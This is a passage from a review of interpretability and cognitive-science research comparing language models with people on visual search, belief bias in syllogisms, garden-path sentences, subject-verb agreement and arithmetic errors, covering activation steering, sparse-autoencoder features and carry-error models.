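Zhang and colleagues provide the largest direct comparison of models with people. They tested 1,250 people and three Google models (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning switched off, and Gemma 3 27B) on flat and three-dimensional images containing 4 to 256 items. Across 18 kinds of display, the error rates of people and models had a rank correlation of 0.82. Zhang and colleagues point out that this similarity could arise because some images are harder for any observer.

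One comparison separates people from models more clearly. These are the distractors in two displays of 128 items, each with a yellow square as the target:

| Display | Yellow circles | Blue squares | Blue circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of distractor | 64 | 63 | 0 |
| Three kinds of distractor | 42 | 43 | 42 |

People found displays with three kinds of distractor easier, probably because they ignored everything blue and had fewer yellow items left to check. The models did worse on these displays. A simple version of the interference account predicts the opposite, because blue circles, which share no feature with the yellow square, replaced a third of the distractors that did share one.

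Campbell and colleagues' feature triplets might explain why the models reported absent targets, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. A yellow circle, a blue circle and a blue square form a triplet that could produce an illusory yellow square. The models did tend to answer "present" when there were three kinds of distractor. But triplets cannot be the only cause. Displays with only two kinds of distractor contain no triplets when the target is absent, yet the models still reported a target in more than half of the largest ones.

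People and models also responded differently when the target was absent. People usually took longer and were more accurate than when it was present. The models often favoured either "present" or "absent", depending on the display. In three-dimensional scenes where the target differed from the distractors only in its combination of colour, shape and texture, they missed up to 79 per cent of targets but almost never reported one that was absent. A model that gives the same answer to every picture will be right half the time, so some of the decline in accuracy may reflect a default answer instead of binding errors.

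Newer models can search displays of moderate size accurately. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, found that GPT-4o was at chance in a conjunction search with 32 letters, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were 98 per cent correct. Wick used the number of reasoning tokens as a substitute for reaction time. The table shows the increase for each added item:

| Search | Target present | Target absent |
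|---|---|---|
| People, conjunction | 9.2 ms | 25.7 ms |
| GPT-5.5, conjunction | 5.0 tokens | 2.9 tokens |
| GPT-5.5, black T among black Ls | 3.8 tokens | 12.5 tokens |

GPT-5.5 reversed the human pattern in the conjunction search. Wick suggests that the model may use tokens to confirm a target it has already found. But the model followed the human pattern when searching for a black T.

Claude Opus 4.8 found the black T without error while writing only three or four tokens per picture, however many letters there were. Accurate search evidently does not require examining each object in writing. The model might still examine objects in sequence across its layers, or it might process them in parallel with a better way of keeping their features apart. Wick could not determine which from accuracy and token counts, and had no access to the model's internal states.

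## Interference in logical reasoning and sentence comprehension

Knowledge of the world can interfere with logic, much as outdated values interfere with a model's memory by competing with the current one. Take the argument "No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines." The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. If we replace "dogs" with "tables", the premises stay true but the conclusion becomes false. People often accept such arguments because they believe the conclusion, an error psychologists call belief bias.

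### Crossing logic with belief

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. To separate logic from belief, experimenters cross valid and invalid arguments with plausible and implausible conclusions. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, give an example of each combination:

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
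|---|---|---|
| Valid | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. |
| Invalid | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. |

The valid examples assume that labradors and canines exist. Someone who judged only by plausibility would be right about the top-left and bottom-right arguments and wrong about the other two.

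Bertolazzi and colleagues tested ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-32B had these accuracies when it had to answer immediately:

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid | 67.5% | 98.0% |

They define

content effect = ½ × [(valid plausible − valid implausible) + (invalid implausible − invalid plausible)]

For Qwen2.5-32B, this is ½ × (39.1 + 30.5) = 34.8 percentage points, or 0.348. A model that judged only by plausibility would score 1. A model that always judged validity correctly would score 0, as would one that called every argument valid, so a general preference for one answer does not count as belief bias.

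All ten models showed bias when they answered immediately, with content effects from 0.06 to 0.42. Reasoning in writing first reduced Qwen2.5-32B's content effect to about 0.10. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), 12 of 14 models were biased, but the gap was under 2 points in the best models and as much as 47 points in weaker ones.

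At least two mechanisms could produce this bias. A model might be poor at judging validity and rely on plausibility when unsure, or it might judge validity well but mix up that judgement with one about plausibility. The four accuracies cannot distinguish between these mechanisms.

### Directions for validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the second mechanism. They had models judge arguments as valid or invalid and, in a separate task, judge single statements as true or false. They recorded the models' internal state just before each answer. To get the validity direction, they subtracted the average state before "invalid" from the average state before "valid". They calculated the plausibility direction in the same way, subtracting the average for "false" from the average for "true".

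In late layers, adding or subtracting a direction reversed nearly all of a model's answers on the task the direction came from. Each direction also reversed answers on the other task. It reversed more than three quarters of them in at least one layer in nine of the ten models, and about half in the tenth, Qwen3-4B.

The two directions were also similar. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, they scored between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models the researchers examined most closely. For comparison, the researchers calculated directions for whether a request was harmless and whether one category included another. These scored between −0.17 and 0.13 when compared with the validity direction.

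"Valid" and "true" are both words of approval, so a direction measured just before the answer may partly reflect approval in general. The control tasks only partly address this, because "harmless" is less clearly a word of approval and the name for a broader category is not one.

The researchers also sorted arguments by the model's own answers, which belief bias had already affected. Given Qwen2.5-32B's accuracies and equal numbers of each kind of argument, 68 per cent of the arguments it classified as valid would have plausible conclusions, compared with 33 per cent of those it classified as invalid. The validity direction would then partly reflect plausibility even if the model represented the two separately. This cannot fully explain the similarity between the validity and plausibility directions, because they were about as similar when models wrote out their reasoning and gave much less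 biased answers.

### What a correlation adds to an intervention

Bertolazzi and colleagues then tested whether models with more similar directions were more biased. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect (95 per cent confidence interval 0.010 to 0.101). This estimate controls for differences between models and for whether the model reasoned in writing.

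Steering along the plausibility direction can change a model's judgement of validity, but perhaps through a pathway that the model does not normally use. The correlation comes from unaltered models, and there would be little reason to expect more similarity in the more biased models if steering worked only through such a pathway. But the correlation alone might have a common cause, such as weaker training, or reflect the sorting problem above. The two results together are therefore better evidence than either alone, although ten models from three families are a small sample.

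Writing out the reasoning greatly reduced the bias but did not reliably change how similar the directions were, so similar directions are not enough to produce a strong bias.

The researchers also tried to separate validity from plausibility. They subtracted the average state on the true-or-false task from the average state on the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result to a late layer as the model judged arguments. Qwen2.5-32B's content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, while its accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent.

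These figures imply a trade-off. The reported accuracy is the average of the four cells, and the content effect is the gap in accuracy between the cells where logic and plausibility agree and those where they conflict. Accuracy must therefore have risen from 64 to about 79 per cent where they conflict and fallen from 99 to about 86 per cent where they agree. If the model had already judged validity accurately and merely mixed plausibility into that judgement, separating the two should have improved its overall accuracy more. The result is consistent with a model that has limited logical ability and relies on plausibility, though the added vector may also have disrupted some of its reasoning.

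### Steering towards correct answers

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) steered models using the difference between their average states before correct answers and before wrong ones. With the best multiple of this difference for each model, steering reduced the bias in six of eight models that received no worked examples. Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy rose from 58 to 74 per cent.

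In the two models that did not improve, a negative multiple generally raised accuracy on valid arguments and a positive one raised it on invalid arguments. The vector apparently changed how likely the model was to answer "valid", so a fixed multiple that helped on one kind of argument hurt on the other. Valentino and colleagues therefore chose the sign separately for each argument. They compared the model's internal state with stored states for arguments of known validity, and steered towards "valid" if most of the closest matches were valid. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 78 to 93 per cent.

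Although this is a large improvement, the stored examples supply a judgement of validity from outside the model. The result shows that the model's states contain information about validity that the model was not fully using, but the intervention may not have removed the cause of the bias.

The bias scores in the two studies are not comparable. Valentino and colleagues average two gaps in accuracy, one between plausible and implausible arguments and the other between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility. If the gaps are taken as absolute values, a model that labels every argument valid and a model that labels arguments only by their plausibility both score 50 out of 100. Part of the reported reduction in bias may therefore come from a weaker general tendency to give one answer.

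Neither study identifies the components responsible. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) summarises earlier work that looked for them and found a three-stage circuit for syllogisms, along with other attention heads that carry information about beliefs and interfere with the circuit.

### Garden-path sentences

Interference can also come from a reader's own first interpretation. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers initially take "the deer" to be what the man hunted. They slow down at "ran", which shows that the deer is the subject of a new clause. Psychologists use these garden-path sentences to study whether people consider one interpretation at a time or several, and how they recover from a wrong one.

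Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, asked the same questions about two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. One of their fragments was "After the politician signed the bill". If the next word is "was", the bill is the subject of a new clause. A comma there would instead suggest that the politician signed the bill, the garden-path reading.

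Hanna and Mueller examined the models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a model's internal state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often tell what a feature detects from the text that activates it. Hanna and Mueller estimated how much each feature affected the model's preference between the two continuations, then labelled the influential ones by hand.

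They found 65 influential features in Pythia for fragments of this type. Many in the early layers only detected particular words, such as "the", which doesn't indicate the correct reading. Features in later layers detected grammatical roles, including subjects, objects and the ends of clauses.

As expected, Pythia's preference reversed when Hanna and Mueller turned up the subject features at "bill", turned off the object features and adjusted the features for the ends of clauses. Changing the same number of random features did not reverse it. The reversal also occurred on a larger set of nearly 8,000 sentences.

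However, the 65 features are not the complete mechanism. Their faithfulness score was 3.48, far from the ideal of 1. Hanna and Mueller suggest that they missed many features that favour the garden-path reading. The score for another type of garden path was only 0.20.

### One reading or several?

On ambiguous fragments, more than half of the features for each reading were active on average. Hanna and Mueller conclude that the model represents both readings at once. They also trained probes to recover grammatical structure. The probes assigned some probability to both readings, but they did so even for fragments that allow only one, so this result adds little support for the conclusion.

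Features from sparse autoencoders may also be an unreliable guide to grammar. *Priors in Time* (2025) compared garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat" with controls such as "The sailors man the boat". The relation between the subject's features and the verb's differed greatly between the two kinds of sentence, though it should be similar because "man" is the verb in both.

Holding several readings at once might explain why models typically show much smaller garden-path effects than people, since "ran" should be less surprising to a model that has kept the correct reading. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) tested this with models that build explicit grammatical structures. Limiting the number of structures increased the effect, but it remained orders of magnitude smaller than in people, even when the researchers excluded the correct reading in advance.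 They suggest that people need a further process, such as reanalysing the sentence.

*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) reports that ordinary language models trained on some garden-path sentences can match human slowdowns on new ones. The size of the slowdown therefore cannot show whether reanalysis is necessary to explain it. A model's fit to human data is weak evidence for its mechanism if researchers can adjust the model until it fits.

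### Do comprehension questions measure parsing?

Another common test is to ask questions about the sentence afterwards. After reading "The boy fed the chicken smiled", in which someone else fed the chicken to the boy, people often say that the boy fed the chicken. This could mean that they have kept their initial misreading, and researchers often interpret models' answers in the same way.

Hanna and Mueller tested whether the features that influenced how Gemma 2 2B processed the sentence also influenced its answers to questions about it. Gemma answered 83 per cent of questions correctly for one type of garden path and 71 per cent for the other. The features that mattered for the answers overlapped by 0 and 0.2 per cent with those that mattered during reading. Many of the answer features simply promoted "Yes" or "No", and some of the "Yes" features responded to phrases such as "Of course".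 Turning the grammatical features up or down barely affected accuracy.

The low overlap alone would be weak evidence, because both sets of features were incomplete. Gemma's reading circuits had faithfulness scores of only 0.07 and 0.23. The interventions make the conclusion more convincing, because changing features that affected the next word had little effect on the answers.

A model's answer is therefore not enough to show whether it parsed the sentence correctly. Asking some questions whose correct answer is "yes" and some whose correct answer is "no" at least reveals a general preference for one of them. Pythia, for example, scored exactly 50 per cent, often because it gave the same answer to everything. The probability a model assigns to the next word is a more direct measure of parsing.

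### Traces of an abandoned reading

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, later found that an abandoned reading can affect a model in ways that questions may miss. Ding borrowed a method called structural priming, which relies on people's tendency to reuse grammatical structures they have just encountered. After giving models the sentence about the deer, Ding measured whether they treated "the baby" in "While the nurse washed the baby" as the object of "washed".

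Garden-path sentences lack the comma that writers would normally use, and their verbs often take objects. Either feature might affect the next sentence, so Ding included versions with a comma and versions with a verb that cannot take an object, such as "slept". The remaining effect was positive in all 22 models in the main experiment and, on average, 76 per cent as large as the effect of a sentence in which the noun really was the object.

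A transformer cannot revise its earlier states, so the states for "the deer" still reflect the text before "ran". Ding used activation patching to test whether these states caused the effect. Replacing them removed almost all of the effect in models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. The states after "ran" instead lowered the models' surprisal at later garden paths.

Some of the effect may come from the string of words rather than from a full parse. Ding placed "hunted the deer" in a passive clause, where the deer cannot be the object. The typical effect was only 12 per cent as large as after a garden path, but 45 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B.

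Ding's results are compatible with Hanna and Mueller's. A model can answer a question without using the grammatical features that guided its reading, and still be influenced by the abandoned interpretation when it continues the text.

### Agreement errors

People sometimes say "The keys to the cabinet is" when they should say "are". These errors are more common when the noun just before the verb differs in number from the subject. To avoid them, a speaker has to keep track of the subject's number while processing the other noun.

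Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, studied how recurrent networks make verbs agree with their subjects. A recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, reads one word at a time and cannot look back, so it has to carry the subject's number forward in its internal state. In 2019 Lakretz and colleagues had found an English network in which two of the 1,300 units carried number across an intervening noun, one for singular subjects and the other for plural ones. Ablating either unit reduced accuracy towards chance for the relevant subjects but did not impair agreement over short distances, which other units handled.

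The 2020 study found a similar mechanism in 20 networks trained on Italian. When a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb, ablating two units reduced average accuracy to chance. Ablating more units reduced it to around 10 per cent, because the networks defaulted to the singular.

With so few units, a network should have difficulty tracking two subjects at once. In "The son that the girls near the father love avoids the farmer", the network has to store the fact that "son" is singular until it reaches "avoids", which leaves its long-distance units unavailable for "girls". It should therefore make more errors on the inner verb, "love", than on the outer verb, "avoids", even though the outer verb is farther from its subject. It should make fewer errors on "love" without "near the father", because the short-distance units could then help.

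Lakretz and colleagues confirmed these predictions in the network and then tested 61 Italian speakers, who had to spot verbs of the wrong number. These are the results when the two subjects differed in number:

| Pattern | Network | People |
|---|---|---|
| More errors on the inner verb than on the outer verb | Yes | Yes |
| Greater difficulty with the inner verb when a phrase separates it from its subject | Yes | Not reliably |
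| Accuracy below chance on the separated inner verb | Yes | No |

The first pattern is evidence against the idea that errors depend only on the distance between subject and verb. But any mechanism that retains the outer subject more reliably than the inner one would also produce it, however many units or neurons the mechanism uses. The second prediction was more specific to the network's combination of long-distance and short-distance units, and the human data did not confirm it. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that people use a similar mechanism. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that people may be able to track two subjects but not three, but testing this would require another experiment.

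### Subject tracking in transformers

Transformers can attend to the subject when they reach the verb, so they have less need for units that carry the subject's grammatical number forward. GPT-2 Small has four attention heads that tend to attend from a verb to its subject. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested whether the model depends on these heads. They used sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" suits the flower and "made" suits the bed.

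They forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun. The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 means the model continues as if the subject were the only noun and 0 means it continues as if the wrong noun were the only one. The model still usually preferred continuations that suited the subject.

The comparison with random heads was inconclusive. When Timkey and Linzen compared only pairs of words such as "blooming" and "made", redirecting random heads had a larger effect than redirecting the four heads in 12 per cent of simulations, too many to conclude that the four were special. When they considered all possible next words, the figure was 3.5 per cent, which gives some support for the four heads having a special role. They suggest that the model has other sources of information about the subject, or that the heads mattered more earlier in training. They tested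 which noun the model treats as the subject, so their results do not directly show how GPT-2 tracks number.

A much smaller transformer depended heavily on a single attention connection. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a model with two layers and one attention head per layer, trained only on simple agreement sentences without the redundant cues of ordinary English. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the researchers had to block it in both layers. Transformers can therefore also develop a mechanism that fails when one connection is blocked, at least when the model and its training data offer few alternatives.

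Larger models may not use a single agreement rule. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) analysed agreement errors at different stages of training and found that a distracting noun did not uniformly lower accuracy. The researchers suggest that models may rely on more specific patterns or surface cues. If so, a lesion that impairs agreement in one kind of sentence might leave it intact in another.

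## Error patterns in arithmetic and rival accounts of how models calculate

Arithmetic allows unusually sharp tests of how a person or a model calculates, because a wrong sum can be any of thousands of numbers and an account of the calculation can predict exactly which one. Verb errors are less informative because the verb can only be singular or plural. Researchers have proposed several accounts of how language models calculate, and each has to explain the models' mistakes as well as their correct answers.

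### Diagnosing a faulty procedure

To diagnose a child's subtraction bug, Brown and Burton worked out the answers each known bug would produce on a test and looked for the bug whose answers best matched the child's.

When subtracting, a child may take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, or borrow ten but forget to reduce the next column by one.

| Problem | Correct answer | Smaller from larger | Borrowing without reducing |
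|---|---|---|---|
| 58 − 12 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 72 − 37 | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| 42 − 18 | 24 | 36 | 34 |

The first problem needs no borrowing, so both bugs give the right answer. Both give 45 on the second, so that answer shows an error but doesn't identify the bug. The bugs give different answers only on the third. Children also make careless slips, so one answer is not enough to diagnose a bug. But a child who guesses will match a predicted two-digit answer only about one time in a hundred, so even a few matches on new problems are strong evidence.

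### Two systems that fail on the same problems

Researchers sometimes compare a model with people, or with another model, by checking whether they fail on the same problems. Two accurate systems will agree on most problems anyway. A measure called error consistency corrects for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both systems are right or both are wrong. Suppose each answers 80 per cent of problems correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of problems and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, so the expected agreement is 68 per cent. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

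Two systems with nothing in common can have the same κ if some problems are harder than others. Suppose a third of the problems are hard, and each system independently fails on 60 per cent of those but solves all the rest. Each system still scores 80 per cent. Both are wrong on ⅓ × 0.6 × 0.6 = 12 per cent of problems and both are right on 72 per cent, so they again agree on 84 per cent and κ is 0.5.

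Error consistency also does not take into account what the wrong answers were. Identical wrong answers are better evidence of a shared procedure, but different procedures can also produce the same wrong answer. For example, two children with different bugs can both write 45 for 72 − 37.

### Three accounts of how models add

Many models have a single token for every number up to some limit, such as 999 in Llama 3. The token for 833 doesn't show that the number consists of an 8 and two 3s, so the model has to learn its own way of representing the number.

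*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the errors models make in arithmetic. If a model stored 833 as a single quantity, small inaccuracies should produce nearby answers such as 831 or 834. If it stored each digit separately, it could get one digit wrong and the others right, giving 633 or 823. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of errors affected a single digit, often not the last one.

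Levy and Geva then trained probes that place each digit on a circle, like a clock face with ten hours. The probes recovered every digit of a number about 91 per cent of the time, whereas a similar probe for the number as a whole succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. To test whether the model uses these digit codes, they gave it problems such as 375 + 0 and moved the code for one digit halfway round its circle. Moving the 7, for example, should turn 375 into 325. The model gave the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent expected from a random replacement. The codes evidently influence the answer, but the low success rate suggests that the model also uses other information. Adding zero only requires the model to repeat a number, so this experiment does not show how it adds.

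Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that models place each number on several circles at once. In their account, the internal state for a number *a* is a weighted combination of nine quantities:

*a*, together with cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The circle with *T* = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, the circle with *T* = 10 gives the last digit, and the circle with *T* = 100 gives the position between 0 and 99. The term *a* stretches the circles into a helix.

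With numbers in this form, a model can add by adding angles, without a separate step for carrying. For 27 + 35, the angles on the circle with *T* = 10 are 0.7 and 0.5 of a turn. They add up to 1.2 turns, which ends at 0.2, so the last digit is 2. On the circle with *T* = 100, the angles are 0.27 and 0.35 of a turn, which add up to 0.62, so the answer is 62.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They replaced GPT-J's state for one number with a helix fitted to another number and measured how much the logit of the new sum rose. It rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's real state for the new number and 3.09 when they used a polynomial with the same number of terms. Their results suggest that feed-forward layers in the second half of the model build a helix for the sum, which later layers convert into an answer. They could not identify how the model combines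 the two original helices.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue instead that models use a "bag of heuristics". They found neurons in Llama 3 8B that respond to simple patterns, such as an even first number or an answer between 150 and 180. Many of these neurons raise the logits of answers that fit their pattern. For 226 − 68, several of them each raise the logit of 158 slightly, and together they make it the most probable answer. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern.

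When Nikankin and colleagues ablated all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. Accuracy on other problems generally fell less. In a second experiment, they chose neurons separately for each problem. Ablating neurons whose patterns matched the problem lowered accuracy far more than ablating the same number of neurons whose patterns did not. They could therefore use the numbers in a problem to predict which neurons it depends on.

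### What each account predicts about errors

The accounts lead to different expectations about wrong answers to 27 + 35 = 62:

| How the model represents or computes the sum | Likely wrong answers |
|---|---|
| As a single quantity | 61 or 63 |
| As separate digits | Numbers with one wrong digit, such as 32 or 68 |
| On circles | 52 or 72, which have the right last digit and are close on the circle with *T* = 100 |
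| By a bag of heuristics | Numbers that fit most of the same patterns, such as other even numbers near 60 |

The last row is an extrapolation, because Nikankin and colleagues did not predict particular wrong answers. They compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The problems it got wrong fitted more patterns on average, but the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. This might explain why the model failed, but it does not explain which number it gave instead.

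Of the wrong numbers GPT-J gave, 46 per cent were 10 too low and 28 per cent were 10 too high. This counts against the single-quantity account but fits the other three. An answer that is 10 too low could also come from a failure to carry. If so, the last digits of the two numbers being added should sum to at least 10 more often for these errors than for others. Even with roughly a thousand wrong numbers to examine, Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference, so they rejected the carrying explanation.

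"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" suggests that the errors arise when the model converts its helical representation of the sum into an answer. GPT-J's logits peak every ten numbers, so when the correct answer is 62, 52 and 72 also score highly. The logits are also slightly higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why errors of −10 are more common than errors of +10.

### Rivals or different levels of description?

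These accounts overlap. Levy and Geva's circle for the last digit is the same as Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle with *T* = 10. The codes for the tens digit are also similar. For 27, the circle for the tens digit gives an angle of 72 degrees, and the circle with *T* = 100 gives about 97 degrees. The tens-digit angle stays at 72 degrees from 20 to 29 and jumps to 108 degrees at 30, while the *T* = 100 angle increases by 3.6 degrees with every number. A probe trained to find one of these codes would probably partly succeed even if the model used the other.

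Circles and heuristics may describe different levels of one mechanism. A neuron that reads the circle with period *T* = 2 would respond to even numbers, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a heuristic. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that important neurons in GPT-J respond periodically, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. In Marr's terms, the circles could be the representation and the neurons could be part of its implementation.

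Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that a model first builds a representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it, while Nikankin and colleagues argue that it reaches the answer through many small contributions that follow no single procedure. Patching a helix for the sum into GPT-J restored much of the correct answer's logit, which supports the first view. The same patch worked less well in Llama 3.1 8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that this model also uses other methods. Nikankin and colleagues took their main results from the closely related Llama 3 8B, so each group may be right about the model it studied most.

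All three accounts rest partly on interventions. But most of this work concerns numbers that fit into a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with a separate token for each digit may calculate differently.

### Errors caused by tokenization

People usually add from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it. A model writes an answer from left to right, so it has to work out whether a carry will reach the first digits before writing the later ones.

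The division of numbers into tokens can make this harder. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, studied versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March 2023, which split numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left. Adding commas to the numbers makes the groups start from the right instead:

| | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
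| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Answer | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |

Without commas, the answer's digit groups do not line up with those of the numbers above, because the answer has an extra digit. Commas raised accuracy from 76 to 98 per cent in GPT-3.5 and from 84 to 99 per cent in GPT-4. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well. Adding extra tokens while still grouping the digits from the left did not help, so the benefit did not come from giving the model more steps to compute.

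When the answer was longer than both numbers and there were no commas, GPT-3.5 was right only 8 per cent of the time. In its wrong answers of the correct length, the first three digits were always right and the fourth was always wrong. Singh and Strouse note that cognitive scientists often treat such regular errors as evidence of a systematic process. But this pattern is weaker evidence than a subtraction bug, which lets researchers predict the wrong digit as well as its position. GPT-3.5's fourth digit was wrong by varying amounts, and errors of one were only slightly more common than others.

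In nearly all the other errors, the last digit of a token was off by one. The correct digit depends on the carry from a token the model has not yet written.

### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that models predict the carry into each column from only the digits in the column to its right. For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so the hundreds column receives a carry whatever the units are. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds column receives a carry only if the units produce one, and a model that uses only the tens digits can't reliably predict that carry.

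Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, released in 2023 and 2024, use a separate token for each digit. In tests, both models usually got the first digit right except when the tens digits added up to 9. They often made errors on these problems whether the units produced a carry, as in 246 + 155, or not, as in 256 + 142. While the models were generating the first digit, probes recovered the answer's tens digit much more accurately than its units digit, for which accuracy stayed below 24 per cent. Llama 3 8B generates three digits at a time, but it made similar errors on six-digit numbers when a carry into its first token began more than one column away.

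Baeumel and colleagues also predicted how often the first digit should be correct. Two digits can have 19 different sums, from 0 to 18, and the model has to guess only when the sum is 9. If half of those guesses are right, the expected accuracy is (18 + 0.5) / 19 = 97.4 per cent. Gemma scored 97 to 98 per cent and Mistral 95 to 97 per cent. However, the 19 sums are not equally common. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so the account should predict about 95 per cent. Gemma did better than that, so it must sometimes have done more than guess.

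The study did not include interventions. The errors and the probes suggest that the models have little information about later columns, but a weak result from a simple probe cannot show that the information is absent.

### Long sums in the leading models of 2025

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and told them to write only the answer. Every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew longer, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

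Most mistakes were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456, shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum, a match that would happen by chance about 0.002 per cent of the time. In a close carry error, the model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10.

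| Model | Wrong answers that fit one of the two types |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |

Claude made mostly close-carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 made mostly misalignment errors. All three models date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so these proportions may no longer apply.

Tokenization again seems to matter for digit misalignment. GPT-5 splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Claude most often shifted a number by three places, and Gemini by one. These shifts match the size of each model's tokens, as far as Bie and colleagues could infer it from outside the models.

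Errors on close carries looked independent of one another. If a model makes an error on each close carry with probability *p*, its chance of getting *n* of them right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.05 and 15 close carries, that chance is 46 per cent. Bie and colleagues checked how many close carries models handled correctly before their first error, and the formula often roughly matched the results. It fitted Gemma 3 27B best, while several other models made fewer errors than expected on the last close carry.

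### Rounding a noisy carry

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for errors of this kind. They suggest that a model calculates the carry by first estimating a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and then rounding it down to a whole number.

Take 123 + 392 + 136. The tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. The carry potential into the hundreds column is

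14/10 + 11/100 = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51

Rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the answer begins with 6, which is correct (651).

Wen and colleagues assume that the model's estimate equals the true potential plus noise from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The model makes an error if the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number. If δ is the part of the potential after the decimal point,

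P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(*z*) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve exceeds *z*. The first term covers carries that are too low and the second covers carries that are too high. With σ = 0.05, the formula gives:

| Carry potential | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| 1.51 | Practically 0 |
| 1.90 | 2% |
| 1.95 | 16% |
| 1.98 | 34% |
| 2.02 | 34% |

For example, 163 + 174 + 161 has a potential of 1.98 in the hundreds column. A slight overestimate changes the carry from 1 to 2 and the answer from 498 to 598. The error rate should therefore rise sharply when the potential is near a whole number and stay uniformly low in between.

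Wen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 problems in which Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers. They stopped each answer at its first error. About 93 per cent of the errors they classified at the fifth digit were off by one. The rate of off-by-one errors peaked near whole numbers and was lowest near the halfway points. The best-fitting curve had σ of about 0.05 and R² = 0.80, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than a flat line at the average error rate. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B showed the same pattern, with R² around 0.7.

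The noise (σ) was greater in sums of more numbers. For Qwen3-4B, it was 0.12 with four numbers and 0.25 with five. At 0.25, the formula predicts errors about 5 per cent of the time even halfway between whole numbers. The pattern differed in the first and last columns.

"Noise" here means variation in the estimate's error from one problem to another. Qwen3-4B would make the same mistake every time it saw the same problem, because Wen and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token. The bell curve describes the variation between problems and stands in for whatever features of the problems cause it.

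### Does the model use a carry potential?
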